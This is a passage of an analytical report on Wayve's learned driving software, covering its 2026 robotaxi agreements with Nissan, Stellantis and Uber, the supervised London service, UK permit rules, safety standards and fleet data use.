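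Wayve's core argument against relying on written rules is that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not expect, as Vijay Badrinarayanan, its vice-president of AI, told Reuters. He said human drivers stay safe because they "adapt conservatively when they do not know what comes next". Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives an example that supports him, in which a vehicle is burning on the road ahead with a clear lane beside it. A rule that only checks for free space would let the car drive past the flames, so Waymo uses a model with broader knowledge to suggest turning round or taking another route.

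False alarms are a further problem. Suppose one path in 100,000 is dangerous, and a checker catches all of those but also rejects one safe path in 10,000. About ten of every eleven rejections would be false alarms. A car that plans ten paths a second would brake unnecessarily about every 17 minutes if the errors were evenly spread. Fabris's slides describe Wayve's safety as having both "high precision" and "high recall". For a checker, high precision would mean that most of its interventions are necessary, and high recall that it misses few dangerous paths. Making a checker more sensitive usually improves recall but reduces precision.

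Waymo nevertheless keeps written rules alongside its learned model, and told Reuters that "end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". A separate validation layer in its cars checks the paths the learned model generates. Waymo designed the model to output recognisable things, such as objects and the layout of the road, partly to give this layer something to check. According to Nikkei Business, Nvidia's system similarly plans one path with conventional software and another with a reasoning model, and an arbitration layer chooses between them in real time.

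Both companies compete with Wayve, and Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show how much its rules contribute. But Badrinarayanan's argument is much stronger against using rules to drive the car than against using them to veto a path. A checker that rejects some of the paths that would cause a crash can be useful, even if it misses many others and can't plan a way past a burning vehicle.

A checker is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the model. If the model produces a dangerous path once in 10,000 junctions and the checker catches nine out of ten of those, one gets through every 100,000 junctions. If both depend on a camera that low sun has blinded, the checker may catch hardly any. Nissan could avoid this shared failure by using its lidar for a separate check.

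### Khastgir's and Koopman's assessments

Siddartha Khastgir, professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and bring to market than conventional ones, but added, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other." Khastgir has worked with Wayve on the test-data framework and on DriveSafeAI, the government-funded research project behind it. *Wayve and WMG launch DriveSafeAI microsite to support AI safety* (Gopal, 2024) quotes him calling Wayve a leading organisation in its field. His department, WMG, is also a partner in a £3 million Nissan project on driverless passenger services in Cambridge, according to Business Quarter's *Nissan takes autonomous driving research onto UK roads* (2026). His ties to both companies make it more telling that he did not call Wayve's approach safer.

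Phil Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said Wayve's way of handling unusual traffic situations was not the only one that might succeed. He expects that deploying driverless systems safely across the United States will take at least a decade and "will most likely demand new innovations". His forecast is about cars with no human to take over, so it doesn't imply that Nissan should delay a supervised minivan in Japan. But it suggests that Wayve will need more than small improvements to its present model before carmakers can remove the driver.

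### What the safety standards require

Three published standards set out how a developer can show that an automated car is safe. They require evidence, some of it hard to produce for a learned system, but none of them requires engineers to follow a model's reasoning from the camera image to the brake pedal.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It would apply to the Elgrand's near-miss if a computer fault had lost the car's command to slow down. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver or others could prevent the harm. The ratings determine an "automotive safety integrity level" from A to D, with D the most demanding. Hitting a pedestrian at a junction would probably get the highest ratings for severity and exposure. With those ratings,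 the level would be B if nearly all drivers could prevent the collision by braking, and D if most couldn't or if the car had no driver. The same fault can therefore require much stricter engineering in a robotaxi than in a supervised car.

The standard also expects developers to trace each safety requirement through the design to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They can do this for the program that sends commands to the brakes, but not for a trained network, because no particular group of parameters implements "slow down for pedestrians at crossings". Developers can instead put strict requirements on the parts around the network, such as the computer, the brakes and any separate checker. Wayve has advertised for an engineer to lead this sort of work on its driving system and the system's integration into vehicles. The job includes tracing the possible effects of a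 component's failure and working backwards from an accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

In the more worrying version of the near-miss, the cameras and computer worked, but the model misjudged the pedestrian. ISO 21448 covers such cases, which it calls insufficiencies of the intended functionality. Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun or a person half hidden by a van, and either improve the system or limit where it operates. They also have to search for unknown dangerous scenes and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, so Nissan would have to consider an owner who comes to trust the system and stops watching the road.

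This standard suits an end-to-end model better, because developers can produce much of the evidence by testing the car's behaviour. The difficulty is deciding when to stop testing. Wayve can show that it has tested a million scenes, but it also has to argue that the car won't fail unexpectedly in too many of the millions it hasn't tested. An explanation of how the model works would help engineers work out where to look for those failures.

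UL 4600, whose drafting Koopman led, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it applies to the robotaxi plans more than to the Elgrand. The developer has to write a safety case, which breaks the claim that the vehicle is safe into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. One claim might be that the car slows down for pedestrians who could step into the road. The evidence might include simulated variations of that situation, tests with dummies and records from the road, along with reasons to believe that these represent the streets where the car will drive. An independent assessor checks whether the argument holds. Wayve has advertised for someone to lead its safety-case work, identify gaps and remaining risks, and discuss the case with customers, so that person may well end up answering Akashi's questions.

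Under UL 4600, the operator has to keep measuring whether the assumptions in the safety case are true after the service starts. If one assumption is that a car brakes hard for a pedestrian no more than once every 10,000 km, and the fleet does so once every 2,000 km, the developer has to find out why and correct the software or the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

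## 2026: robotaxi agreements and the London service

Under Wayve's plan for driverless taxis, a carmaker builds the vehicle, Wayve supplies the software that drives it, and Uber provides the passengers. Nissan signed a memorandum with Wayve and Uber for this arrangement in March 2026, and Stellantis did the same in June. The first service, which opened in London in September, only partly follows the plan. It uses modified Fords, although Ford isn't one of Wayve's customers, and each car has a licensed driver at the wheel.

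### Who owns the taxis

In its February funding announcement, Wayve wrote that carmakers would provide vehicles capable of Level 4 and that Uber would "own and operate the fleet". This is a change for Uber. Its drivers usually bring their own cars or rent them, and they lose money when a car stands idle. As a fleet owner, Uber would have to buy the cars in advance, then charge, clean, insure and repair them. It would also bear the loss if a regulator took a year longer than expected to approve driverless operation.

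Whether ownership pays depends largely on how busy the cars are. If a car costs *C*, lasts *L* years and makes *n* trips a day, its purchase price adds this much to each trip:

*C* ÷ (365 × *L* × *n*)

If a robotaxi has an invented price of £60,000 and lasts five years, the car adds £1.64 to the cost of each trip at 20 trips a day, or £4.11 at eight. A driver who earns £15 an hour and makes two trips an hour adds another £7.50 per trip. A supervised robotaxi probably costs more to run than an ordinary Uber, because it needs a driver as well as an expensive car. Uber can recover the difference only by removing the driver.

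The companies have been less definite about ownership since February. In the June memorandum with Stellantis, they agreed that Uber would put the vehicles on its network but left their purchase to a later contract. In Tokyo, a local taxi company will run the cars.

### The Nissan Leaf and the Tokyo pilot

In March, Wayve, Uber and Nissan announced a memorandum under which they would begin preparing a Tokyo pilot for late 2026, using Nissan's electric Leaf with the Wayve AI Driver. Wayve had been testing in Japan since early 2025, but this was Uber's first autonomous-car partnership there. Passengers would at first ride with a trained safety operator in the car, according to Youd (2026), in *Nissan, Wayve and Uber to launch robotaxi trials in Tokyo*.

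A few days later, Wayve (2026) described the prototype, which it and Nissan were about to show at an Nvidia conference. The car uses DRIVE Hyperion, Nvidia's reference design for Level 4 vehicles, which specifies a computer and sensors that work together so that carmakers don't have to choose and test every part themselves. The Leaf has cameras and radar all around, a forward-facing lidar and two of Nvidia's Thor processors. It can also carry additional long-range sensors for collecting data and checking the system during development.

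A second processor can serve as a backup if each processor can run at least a simple program that brings the car to a stop. If the driving model needs both processors, the car can no longer drive itself when either one fails. Wayve did not explain which arrangement the Leaf uses. It wrote that Nissan "is developing" a vehicle with fully redundant systems, so the work may not have been finished when the prototype went on show. The pilot could start anyway, because the safety operator can brake and steer if something breaks.

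Nvidia's Hyperion design is also open to Wayve's competitors. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that Uber would add several Hyperion-based fleets to its network, including one in Munich with the driving-software company Autobrains. The Vietnamese carmaker VinFast is working with Autobrains on Hyperion cars for Southeast Asia. A common design saves Nissan and Wayve engineering work, but it also makes it easier for Nissan or Uber to replace Wayve, because another supplier might already have software for almost the same computer and sensors.

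Japan requires licensed taxi companies to operate passenger transport, Just Auto reported, so Uber Japan signed an agreement in August with the Tokyo taxi firm Hinomaru Kotsu. The firm will run the depot and clean, charge, inspect and maintain the cars. Its drivers will sit behind the wheel as safety operators. Uber will supply the app and some operational tools, but it will not operate this fleet in the way Wayve described in February. Just Auto does not name the owner of the cars.

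Hinomaru Kotsu's president, Kazutaka Tomita, presented the project as a response to Japan's driver shortage. The pilot won't relieve that shortage, because each car still needs one of the company's drivers. A later driverless service could, but it would need further approval from the authorities.

On 4 September, News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) still gave the end of 2026 as the trial date. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

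### The June memorandum with Stellantis

Stellantis, Wayve and Uber announced on 17 June that they would "jointly explore" developing and using Level 4 robotaxis. According to Stellantis (2026), the companies would divide the work as in the Nissan project and cooperate on fitting the software to the vehicles, testing them and putting them into service in Europe, North America and elsewhere.

The memorandum is non-binding and provides a framework for later agreements on developing and licensing the technology and on producing and buying the vehicles. The companies did not name a city or say how many vehicles Stellantis would build, which model it would use, what a vehicle would cost or when the first one would carry a passenger. The Level 2++ agreement that Stellantis and Wayve had announced four weeks earlier did include a launch year.

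These gaps are connected. Stellantis can't give Uber a firm price without knowing roughly how many vehicles it will build, because it has to spread the cost of designing and testing the backup systems over all of them. If that work cost €200 million, for example, it would add €200,000 to each of 1,000 taxis but only €4,000 to each of 50,000. And Uber will find it hard to commit to tens of thousands of taxis before it knows when cities will let them run without drivers.

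The memorandum does not require any of the three companies to buy or build anything, and all three remain free to work with others. The partnership is therefore a fairly weak sign that the industry is converging on Wayve's technology, though Kaity Fischer, Wayve's vice-president of commercial and operations, called it another "strong signal" of this.

### What redundancy adds to a consumer car

Stellantis plans to use what it calls L4-Ready Platforms, vehicles with built-in sensors and the backup systems that driverless operation requires. Its chief executive, Antonio Filosa, had called them "AV Ready Platforms" in February. Their main difference from an ordinary car is that backup systems take over when a part fails.

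If the electronic brake control fails in most cars, the driver can still slow the car with the hydraulic brakes by pressing the pedal harder than usual. A driverless taxi has nobody to press the pedal, so a second system has to detect the fault and stop the car. The same problem arises with other parts.

| What fails | In a typical supervised car | In a driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic braking | The driver presses the pedal | A second unit applies the brakes |
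| Powered steering | The driver turns the wheel with more effort | A second motor or circuit steers |
| Main electrical supply | The driver stops using the mechanical controls | A separate supply keeps brakes, steering and computer running |
| Driving computer | The driver takes over | A backup computer brings the car to a safe stop |
| A camera | The driver looks at the road | Other sensors cover the same area |

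After a failure, the car only has to stop safely, not complete the trip. Stopping safely is much easier on a quiet street than in the middle lane of a motorway, where the backup systems may have to keep working for a minute or more while the car finds a gap.

In theory, adding a second brake controller makes a car far less likely to be left without a working one. Suppose each controller fails on average once in a million hours of driving, and 1,000 taxis each drive ten hours a day, for a total of 3.65 million hours a year. With one controller per car, the fleet would have three or four failures a year. If each car had two fully independent controllers and stopped within a minute of losing either one, both would fail in the same car before it stopped only about once in eight million years.

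Real parts aren't fully independent. Two controllers may share a software bug, come from the same faulty batch or be exposed to the same leak. If 1% of failures affect both, the fleet will have a car with no electronic braking about once every 27 years. That is roughly 100 times less often than with one controller, but far more often than once every eight million years. Engineers therefore try to keep the two systems separate, for instance by giving them different wiring and power supplies. They also have to test the backup regularly, because it can fail unnoticed.

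Redundant hardware does not prevent wrong driving decisions, because a second computer running the same model on the same images will probably make the same mistake. If the software decides to brake too late, duplicate brakes will not correct the delay, even if they work perfectly.

Stellantis also says it engineers the platforms for heavy use. A taxi driven ten hours a day does as much driving in one year as a private car driven an hour a day does in ten, so its brakes, seats and doors wear out much sooner. Private buyers have little reason to pay for that durability or for a second steering system, so Stellantis will probably have to build the taxis as a separate version, even if they share a body and much of the software with its consumer cars.

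### Other partners for the same robotaxis

Stellantis already had two other robotaxi partnerships when it signed with Wayve and Uber. In October 2025 it announced a non-binding agreement with the Chinese developer Pony.ai to test driverless technology in Europe, beginning with electric Peugeot vans in Luxembourg. Later that month it announced a project with Nvidia, Uber and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Nvidia would supply the driving software and Foxconn would help with the hardware. Uber planned to start with 5,000 vehicles, and Stellantis aimed to begin production in 2028.

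Uber could therefore end up with two kinds of Stellantis taxi, one driven by Nvidia's software and the other by Wayve's. Unlike the June memorandum, the Nvidia project has a set number of vehicles and a production date. Stellantis has good reason to continue both projects, because most of the work on brakes, steering and power will be useful whichever software it chooses.

Uber also works with Wayve's competitors. Waymo's cars carry Uber passengers in some American cities, and Uber said in December 2025 that it would also try vehicles from the Chinese company Baidu in London. Wayve may therefore have to compete for trips on Uber's app in London, its home city. Uber owns shares in Wayve, which gives it some reason to prefer Wayve's software, but it will earn more from a competitor's working taxis if Wayve's aren't ready.

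Rivals that do not use Uber's app are also preparing to enter London, according to Ingham (2026) in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*. Waymo planned to launch its own service there in 2026 with the fleet company Moove, and Lyft was working with Baidu on its expansion in Britain.

### The London service

Since 3 September, people in London who order an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort may be offered a Ford Mustang Mach-E with the Wayve AI Driver at no extra cost. They can switch to an ordinary car before the Mach-E arrives. According to Wayve (2026), riders unlock the doors and start the trip in the app, and a screen inside the car, available in 64 languages, shows its planned path. Ingham reported that the cars have camera pods on the roof and mirrors, as well as small radar units.

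Few people will get a ride. Carscoops' *London’s First Robotaxi Is A Ford Mustang EV, And Only 15 Exist* put the fleet at 15 Mustang Mach-Es, compared with roughly 100,000 Ubers in the city. More than 140,000 people had already opted in to being matched with an autonomous car. If each Mach-E made 15 trips a day, each carrying one new rider, the fleet would need more than 20 months to give everyone on that list a ride. Transport for London (TfL), which licenses taxis and private-hire cars in the capital, has approved only a one-year trial.

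The cars can travel anywhere in London except to airports, a much larger area than most robotaxi services start with. This fits Wayve's argument that its software doesn't need a detailed map of each street, but having a driver in the car also makes such a large area possible. If the software can't cope with a blocked lane, the driver can steer around it. An operator without drivers would have to exclude streets that its software couldn't handle reliably, or have another way to get a stuck car moving.

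Olivia Solon of Bloomberg rode in one of the cars on a wet morning in launch week and said the driver's hands still hovered over the wheel, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). A photograph published with *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (Associated Press, 2026) shows another driver in much the same position two days before the launch. A reporter also tried the service for *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (CBS News, 2026), which called London Uber's biggest real-world challenge yet because of its dense layout and many roundabouts.

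A driver who keeps their hands near the wheel can correct a mistake quickly. At 30 km/h, a car travels about 8 metres in a second, so a quick correction may prevent a collision in a narrow street. This is stricter supervision than Nissan's chief engineer practised in Tokyo.

As with Wayve's 500-city tour, a year without crashes would show little about the software alone unless Wayve also published how often drivers intervened. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, because cautious drivers brake before finding out whether the software was about to, so some interventions will have been unnecessary.

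### Why the cars need a licensed driver

TfL licensed the Mach-Es as private-hire vehicles, the category that covers ordinary Ubers. The operator, driver and vehicle for a private-hire trip must each be licensed by the same authority. Ingham reported Uber's statement that TfL's inspectors had confirmed the cars met its policy and safety standards. The driver must sit in the driver's seat, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible for the car even while the software is driving.

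Popa calls the reason for the driver "legal rather than technical". The licence would indeed require a driver even if the software were perfect. But Uber and Wayve chose to apply for that licence when a separate scheme for driverless passenger services had been open since May. They may have chosen the older route because it was quicker, because the software wasn't ready to drive alone, or both.

The newer route is the Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit, which has been legally available since 15 May 2026. Applications for the government's pilot scheme opened a week later, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The scheme allows commercial services without a safety driver, who must always be present under the code of practice that companies normally follow for road trials in Britain.

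### How a driverless taxi gets a permit

Uber and Wayve would need several approvals to remove the drivers from a London fleet. *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, by the law firm Jones Day, describes the process.

The vehicle first needs ordinary approval and registration for British roads. If it breaks any of the usual rules on how vehicles are built and used, the Vehicle Certification Agency can issue a special order that permits it anyway. The government may then list the vehicle as self-driving under a 2018 law. If a listed car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to compensate the victims, who don't first have to prove that Wayve's model was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

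The operator also needs the APS permit to carry paying passengers. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency grants it, but only with the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is TfL. The agency must also consult affected traffic authorities and emergency services where the law requires it. The applicant must show that it is reputable, financially sound and competent to run the service safely.

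Officials first assess the organisation and what its system can do. They then review the safety case, test the system on roads, on tracks and in simulation, and visit the operator to see how it manages the service. The applicant therefore needs more than a strong driving model. For example, it would have to show what happens if a driverless Mach-E stops across a junction at night with a passenger inside: how the car detects that it can't continue, who speaks to the passenger, how soon someone can move the car, and what the company does to prevent the same failure elsewhere.

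Once the service starts, the operator must notify the authorities of collisions, traffic offences and other safety events within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 30 days. It must give notice of cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. Regulators can suspend or withdraw the permit if they have safety concerns.

Pilot permits are expected to last no more than 12 to 18 months, so one that started in January 2027 would run out between January and July 2028. By then, the rest of the Automated Vehicles Act should be taking effect, after which permits can last up to five years. The government's draft safety principles for that permanent system would require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who drive while tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

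Wayve may eventually submit a different car from the Mach-E. Ford designed the Mach-E for private owners who can take over when something breaks, so Wayve would have to add any missing backup systems and prove that they work. A Leaf or a Stellantis vehicle with backup systems built in at the factory would be an easier candidate, though neither is ready for a driverless London service.

### The position in December

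Popa reported that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process by 4 September. On 1 November, EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that the rides still had licensed drivers. Uber and Wayve had not announced a permit application by early December. They may well be preparing one, since officials expect long discussions with companies before a formal application. Carscoops noted at the launch that neither company had said exactly when the cars would run without drivers.

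TfL's consent may be hard to get. Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's transport committee, told Ingham in August that the committee still had many questions about protecting passengers. She did not expect TfL to agree to fully autonomous operation at that stage. The committee examines the work of the Mayor and TfL but doesn't grant permits, so her view doesn't bind TfL.

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, published in October 2026, includes road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and how cars interact with emergency services among the criteria for approving a service. It also has a chapter on London's taxi and private-hire trade, including job losses. Several of these issues have little to do with how well the software drives. A human driver can help a disabled passenger to the door, notice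 that someone has fallen ill or move the car when a firefighter shouts. Uber would have to find other ways to do all of this.

The committee also recommended that the government let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit the size of fleets once the full rules are in place, EconoTimes reported. At present TfL can refuse consent, but the national agency grants the permit. A cap would matter a great deal to Uber's plan, because Uber would have to pay for depots and support staff whether it could run 100 taxis or 10,000. The city could use a cap to stop large numbers of empty cars from adding to traffic.

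Uber and Wayve may have to stop calling the London service "supervised autonomous rides". From 7 January 2027, companies may use words such as "autonomous", "driverless" and "self-driving" in marketing to end users in Britain only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons. The Mach-Es have only private-hire licences. If the rules count Uber's passengers as end users, the companies will have to get the cars listed or rename the service. The restriction will also prevent carmakers from advertising a supervised Wayve system to British buyers as self-driving.

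### France and the other promised cities

On 23 October, at an autonomous vehicle conference in Paris, Wayve announced a collaboration with Nvidia, Stellantis and the French government. The collaboration aims to help autonomous vehicles spread in France and speed up their development in Europe, according to Motorionline's *Guida autonoma in Francia* (2026). This broad aim does not amount to an order for robotaxis or a permit to run them.

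The choice of partners makes sense because Stellantis makes Peugeots and Citroëns and has a large presence in France, Nvidia already supplies the computer for Wayve's Leaf prototype, and the French government can help with the rules. French law already allows driverless passenger services, but only on routes or in zones that the organiser has defined in advance and shown to be safe. Wayve's software may be able to drive in a French town without local training, but the operator would still have to make a safety case for that area.

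Wayve and Uber have promised services in many more places. In February, Wayve wrote of more than ten markets worldwide. By June, the companies spoke of London, Tokyo and ten other cities, starting in 2026, and in September Carscoops reported a total of 12 markets. The companies did not name the other ten in those announcements. Uber's most immediate German project, in Munich, is to use software from Autobrains, so it is not evidence of progress for Wayve.

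Uber has its own target of offering autonomous rides in as many as 15 cities by the end of 2026. That figure covers all the companies whose cars appear on its app, so Uber could reach it even if Wayve's software still drove passengers only in London.

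## December 2026: what supervised cars can contribute to robotaxis

As of early December 2026, Uber passengers in London can ride in a Wayve-driven car, but nobody can buy one yet. Nissan plans to add the software to the Elgrand in fiscal 2027, the year to March 2028, which is between seven and 19 months after the first London ride. On 30 October Ziegler still gave that fiscal year as the start for Japan's Level 2++ cars. No private owner has driven a car with Wayve's software, so Wayve cannot have received recordings of the software's mistakes from owners.

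Wayve wrote in February that it would start robotaxi trials in 2026, before supplying consumer cars from 2027. But it had long presented selling to carmakers as a step towards full autonomy. Auto Express' *Hello Wayve!* quoted a 2024 blog post in which Kendall wrote that driver assistance would let Wayve earn revenue, collect data and build trust, and that data from cars around the world would then help "train and validate full autonomy". For now, recordings from the London taxis are more likely to improve the software that Nissan's customers will get than the reverse.

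Once the consumer cars are on the road, they could bring in licence income, supply driving data, spread the cost of one model across both cars and taxis, and make suitable vehicles and parts cheaper.

### From a takeover to a software update

A supervised car produces its most useful data when its driver takes over. Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (2025) describes one such takeover in downtown Detroit. A Mach-E running Wayve's software stopped at a junction where a construction worker across the street was gesturing to it. The safety operator gestured back and took control.

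Suppose this happens to the owner of an Elgrand. Nissan and Wayve have not explained how their production cars will handle such a moment, but carmakers that learn from customers' cars generally use much the same method. The car's computer holds the last few seconds of sensor data in memory and saves that data when the driver brakes or steers against the system. The saved clip includes the video, the car's speed, the path the software had planned and what the driver did instead. Ordinary dashcam footage lacks the planned path. It also rarely includes situations caused by the software's own driving, which are the ones a network trained by imitation handles worst.

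The car then has to send the clip to a data centre, and it can't send everything. A hypothetical fleet of 50,000 cars, each covering 10,000 miles a year with the system on for 40% of those miles, would log 200 million miles on the system, or about 6.7 million hours at an average of 30 mph. If each car has 11 cameras, like Nissan's prototype, and compresses each camera's video to 5 megabits a second, an hour of driving takes up about 25 gigabytes and a year of the fleet's driving on the system roughly 165 petabytes. In *Tech Unheard Episode 6*, a 2025 podcast from the chip designer Arm, Kendall put Wayve's entire dataset at over 100 petabytes. If drivers took over once every 50 miles and each car sent only 20 seconds of video per takeover, the fleet's total would fall to about 0.55 petabytes.

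Most of those clips would be of little use, because drivers take over when they spot a parking space, change their minds about the route or lose patience. Wayve's search software can pick out the unusual scenes, but a person or another model still has to work out why the driver stepped in. In Detroit, the outward-facing cameras would have recorded the worker's gesture but probably not the operator's reply. A network trained on the clip might learn to set off whenever a worker waves, although here the two people had agreed who would go first. Owners also react late or too sharply, so engineers can't treat every correction as an example of good driving.

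One clip has almost no influence on a model trained on petabytes of data. Engineers therefore look for similar scenes in their archive or generate variations with a world model, and give the whole group more weight in the next round of training. They then adapt the new model to the Elgrand's sensors and computer, test it against the old one, and pass it to Nissan for further tests and release. Kendall told Arm that the learning algorithms are probably less than 1% of the work, and that the rest is building the infrastructure for fast development and, more importantly, evaluating the results.

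A large fleet is most valuable for finding rare events. If something dangerous happens once every ten million miles, the 50,000 cars would record it about 20 times a year. London's 15 taxis, at an assumed 30,000 miles each, would cover 450,000 miles a year and encounter it about once in 22 years. For common events, the taxis may be the better source, because they carry trained drivers who can explain what went wrong and they drive in the kind of traffic a robotaxi must handle.

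### Who controls the recordings

For Wayve, the right to use a recording matters more than who owns it, and several people and companies may have a say in that use. The car's owner and its driver may be different people, the carmaker runs the connection to the car, and pedestrians and other drivers appear in the video without having consented.

In the European Union, video with recognisable faces or number plates generally counts as personal data, so a company needs a legal basis for using it, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people filmed. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required a manufacturer to have a contract with the user before it uses non-personal data from a connected product. Owners can agree to these uses when setting up the car, but there is no similar way to get consent from pedestrians. Developers often blur faces and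 plates to reduce the problem, but blurring faces makes the video less useful for training because the direction of a pedestrian's gaze helps predict whether they are about to step into the road. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so an owner's rights there depend largely on the state.

Wayve's agreements with carmakers also have to settle whether data from one brand's customers can be used to improve another brand's cars or Uber's taxis. The Nissan announcement described both companies learning from customers' driving but did not set out any rights to the data. Stellantis promised "continuous improvement through real world data" without specifying whose data or who may use them. Carmakers normally keep such terms confidential, and Mercedes-Benz has not published its own.

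Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a training set that already combines recordings from Wayve's own cars with data from carmakers and other companies' fleets. No single partner provides enough data to train a capable driving model. Wayve calls this "federated learning", a term that usually means data owners keep their data and share only model updates. But Wayve also describes combining the datasets into a single model, which sounds more like ordinary pooling. A carmaker can withdraw its data much more easily if they never leave its servers.

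Wayve's February announcement does not settle this. It says carmakers can use Wayve's fleet-learning tools to improve "their driving models". If each carmaker's data improve only its own version, a clip of an Elgrand's near-miss in Osaka may not help a robotaxi in Tokyo. If Wayve can use the clip to train its base model, every customer benefits, including Nissan's competitors. Nissan would have a good reason to object, since its cars are due first and would supply most of the early data. It might accept in return for a lower fee, or because it owns shares in Wayve and expects to receive other carmakers' data later. It could also share only clips of dangerous situations, which would give the robotaxis most of the benefit while protecting information about how and where its customers drive.

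### What Wayve measured in 500 cities

Wayve's best evidence for a shared model is its 2025 tour of more than 500 cities. Wayve says it covered the first 90 cities in 90 days, with over 10,000 hours of supervised driving. Half of that driving was in dense urban areas. The cars drove through storms in Montana, around hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps and along narrow back streets in Yokohama. Wayve did not retrain the model along the way, and the cars used no high-definition maps.

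"Zero-shot" means that a model does a task in a new setting without training on data from that setting. The strictest test by that definition was in the cities where Wayve had no local data, which made up 14% of the first 90, or about 13 cities. In another 47%, Wayve had only sparse data from carmakers or other fleets.

Wayve says it had no local data for 219 cities on the full tour, less than 10 kilometres of it for 260 and less than 100 kilometres for "a further 81". The 260 may include the 219, in which case Wayve had less than 100 kilometres of data for 341 cities and more for the remaining 160 or so. If the groups are separate, they add up to 560 cities, which also fits "more than 500". Either way, 219 cities is a large sample of unfamiliar places.

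They were mostly unfamiliar cities in familiar countries, though. By June 2025 Wayve had its own fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo. A model that has learned American traffic lights and lane markings in California can use much of that knowledge in Montana. Moving to a new country takes more work. Autonomous Vehicle International reported in 2025 that after 500 hours of additional American data, the model drove nearly as well on American roads as on British ones. That is still very little data for a country of that size, which helps a carmaker that wants to sell one system nationwide.

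Wayve did not state in either of its written accounts of the tour how often the safety drivers took over. One takeover an hour would have meant 10,000 over the first 90 cities, while one every 100 hours would have meant 100. Wayve's accounts are consistent with either rate, although the first system would be far from driverless and the second much more impressive. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve's measures of safety and comfort were "almost uniform" from country to country. That supports the claim that the skill transfers, but it doesn't show how well the system drives.

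The number of cities is also weak evidence about rare events. The first 90 cities averaged about 111 hours each, and some of that time must have been spent on the roads between them. Wayve could make the evidence much stronger by clearly defining safety-related takeovers and publishing the number per 1,000 miles for both the 219 new cities and London. If the rates were close, the tour would show that the software drives about as well in new cities as in London, where it has the most experience.

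### Moving the model between cars

The model also has to work with different vehicles if it is to serve both family cars and taxis. Alex Persin, who leads the team that trains Wayve's base model, told Microsoft that a learner driver has had 16 or 17 years to develop spatial awareness and coordination before taking perhaps 40 hours of lessons. He compared training the base model to those early years. Adapting the model to a particular car should then need far less data, much as an experienced driver needs only a short time to get used to a van.

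Part of the difficulty comes from camera height. A camera mounted *h* metres above a flat road sees a point *d* metres ahead roughly *h*/*d* radians below the horizon. Suppose a network has trained only on a van with its camera at 1.9 metres, and has learned to estimate distance from that angle. In a saloon with the camera at 1.4 metres, a stopped car 20 metres away appears 0.07 radians below the horizon. On the van, that angle would correspond to 27 metres, so the network overestimates the gap by 7 metres. Differences in lenses, image processing and braking add further errors.

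Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, studied networks that turn camera images into a map of the car's surroundings. When a network had trained with one arrangement of cameras, small changes in their height, position or angle caused large drops in accuracy. Training on images generated from the new viewpoints recovered on average about 15% of the lost accuracy. The networks did not drive, so the result doesn't show how much a complete driving system would suffer. But it suggests that developers need to train on many camera arrangements from the start, as Wayve says it does.

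Wayve's main evidence that its model can move to a new car is how quickly it has built prototypes. Kendall said it had a new Nissan vehicle driving autonomously around Tokyo within four months, and the Stellantis prototype took less than two. These are short times for a car with unfamiliar sensors. But a working prototype doesn't show how much performance the model lost in the move, and Wayve has not published takeover rates for different cars on the same roads.

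An Elgrand and a Leaf taxi will also probably run different networks. Wayve says it "distils" the AI Driver from its large base model, which means training a smaller network to copy the large one. When Sequoia Capital asked whether the same network drives different carmakers' vehicles, Kendall replied that the networks come "from the same family". If Wayve teaches the base model to handle a flooded underpass, both cars can benefit after the next update. But ten million safe miles in Elgrands don't count as the same number in Leafs, because the smaller networks may differ most in rare situations, where they had the fewest examples to copy.

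Computing power could widen the difference between supervised cars and robotaxis. Kendall told Arm that about 200 trillion operations a second are enough for a compelling hands-off system, but that "the jury's still out" on whether they are enough for a general system that lets the driver look away. He expected newer chips, with several hundred to a thousand trillion operations a second, to be enough for that. A carmaker that installs the cheaper computer to keep down the price of a supervised car may therefore sell cars that can never run the taxi version.

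### Vehicles and parts in volume

Consumer cars could also make robotaxis cheaper. The London Mach-Es carry roof pods that were added after the cars were built. If a carmaker builds the sensors in at the factory, it can buy them in bulk, test each car on the assembly line and have ordinary dealers repair it. Kendall argues that this is how companies will put tens or hundreds of thousands of affordable robotaxis on the road.

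The Leaf is the best candidate so far, because it is due to serve as the Tokyo taxi and private buyers may also get it with the new ProPILOT. If both happen, the two versions could share a body, many sensors and spare parts. Nissan would still have to add the backup systems that a driverless car needs. Mercedes-Benz has chosen other software suppliers for its announced S-Class taxis, so its Wayve-driven cars have no corresponding robotaxi yet.

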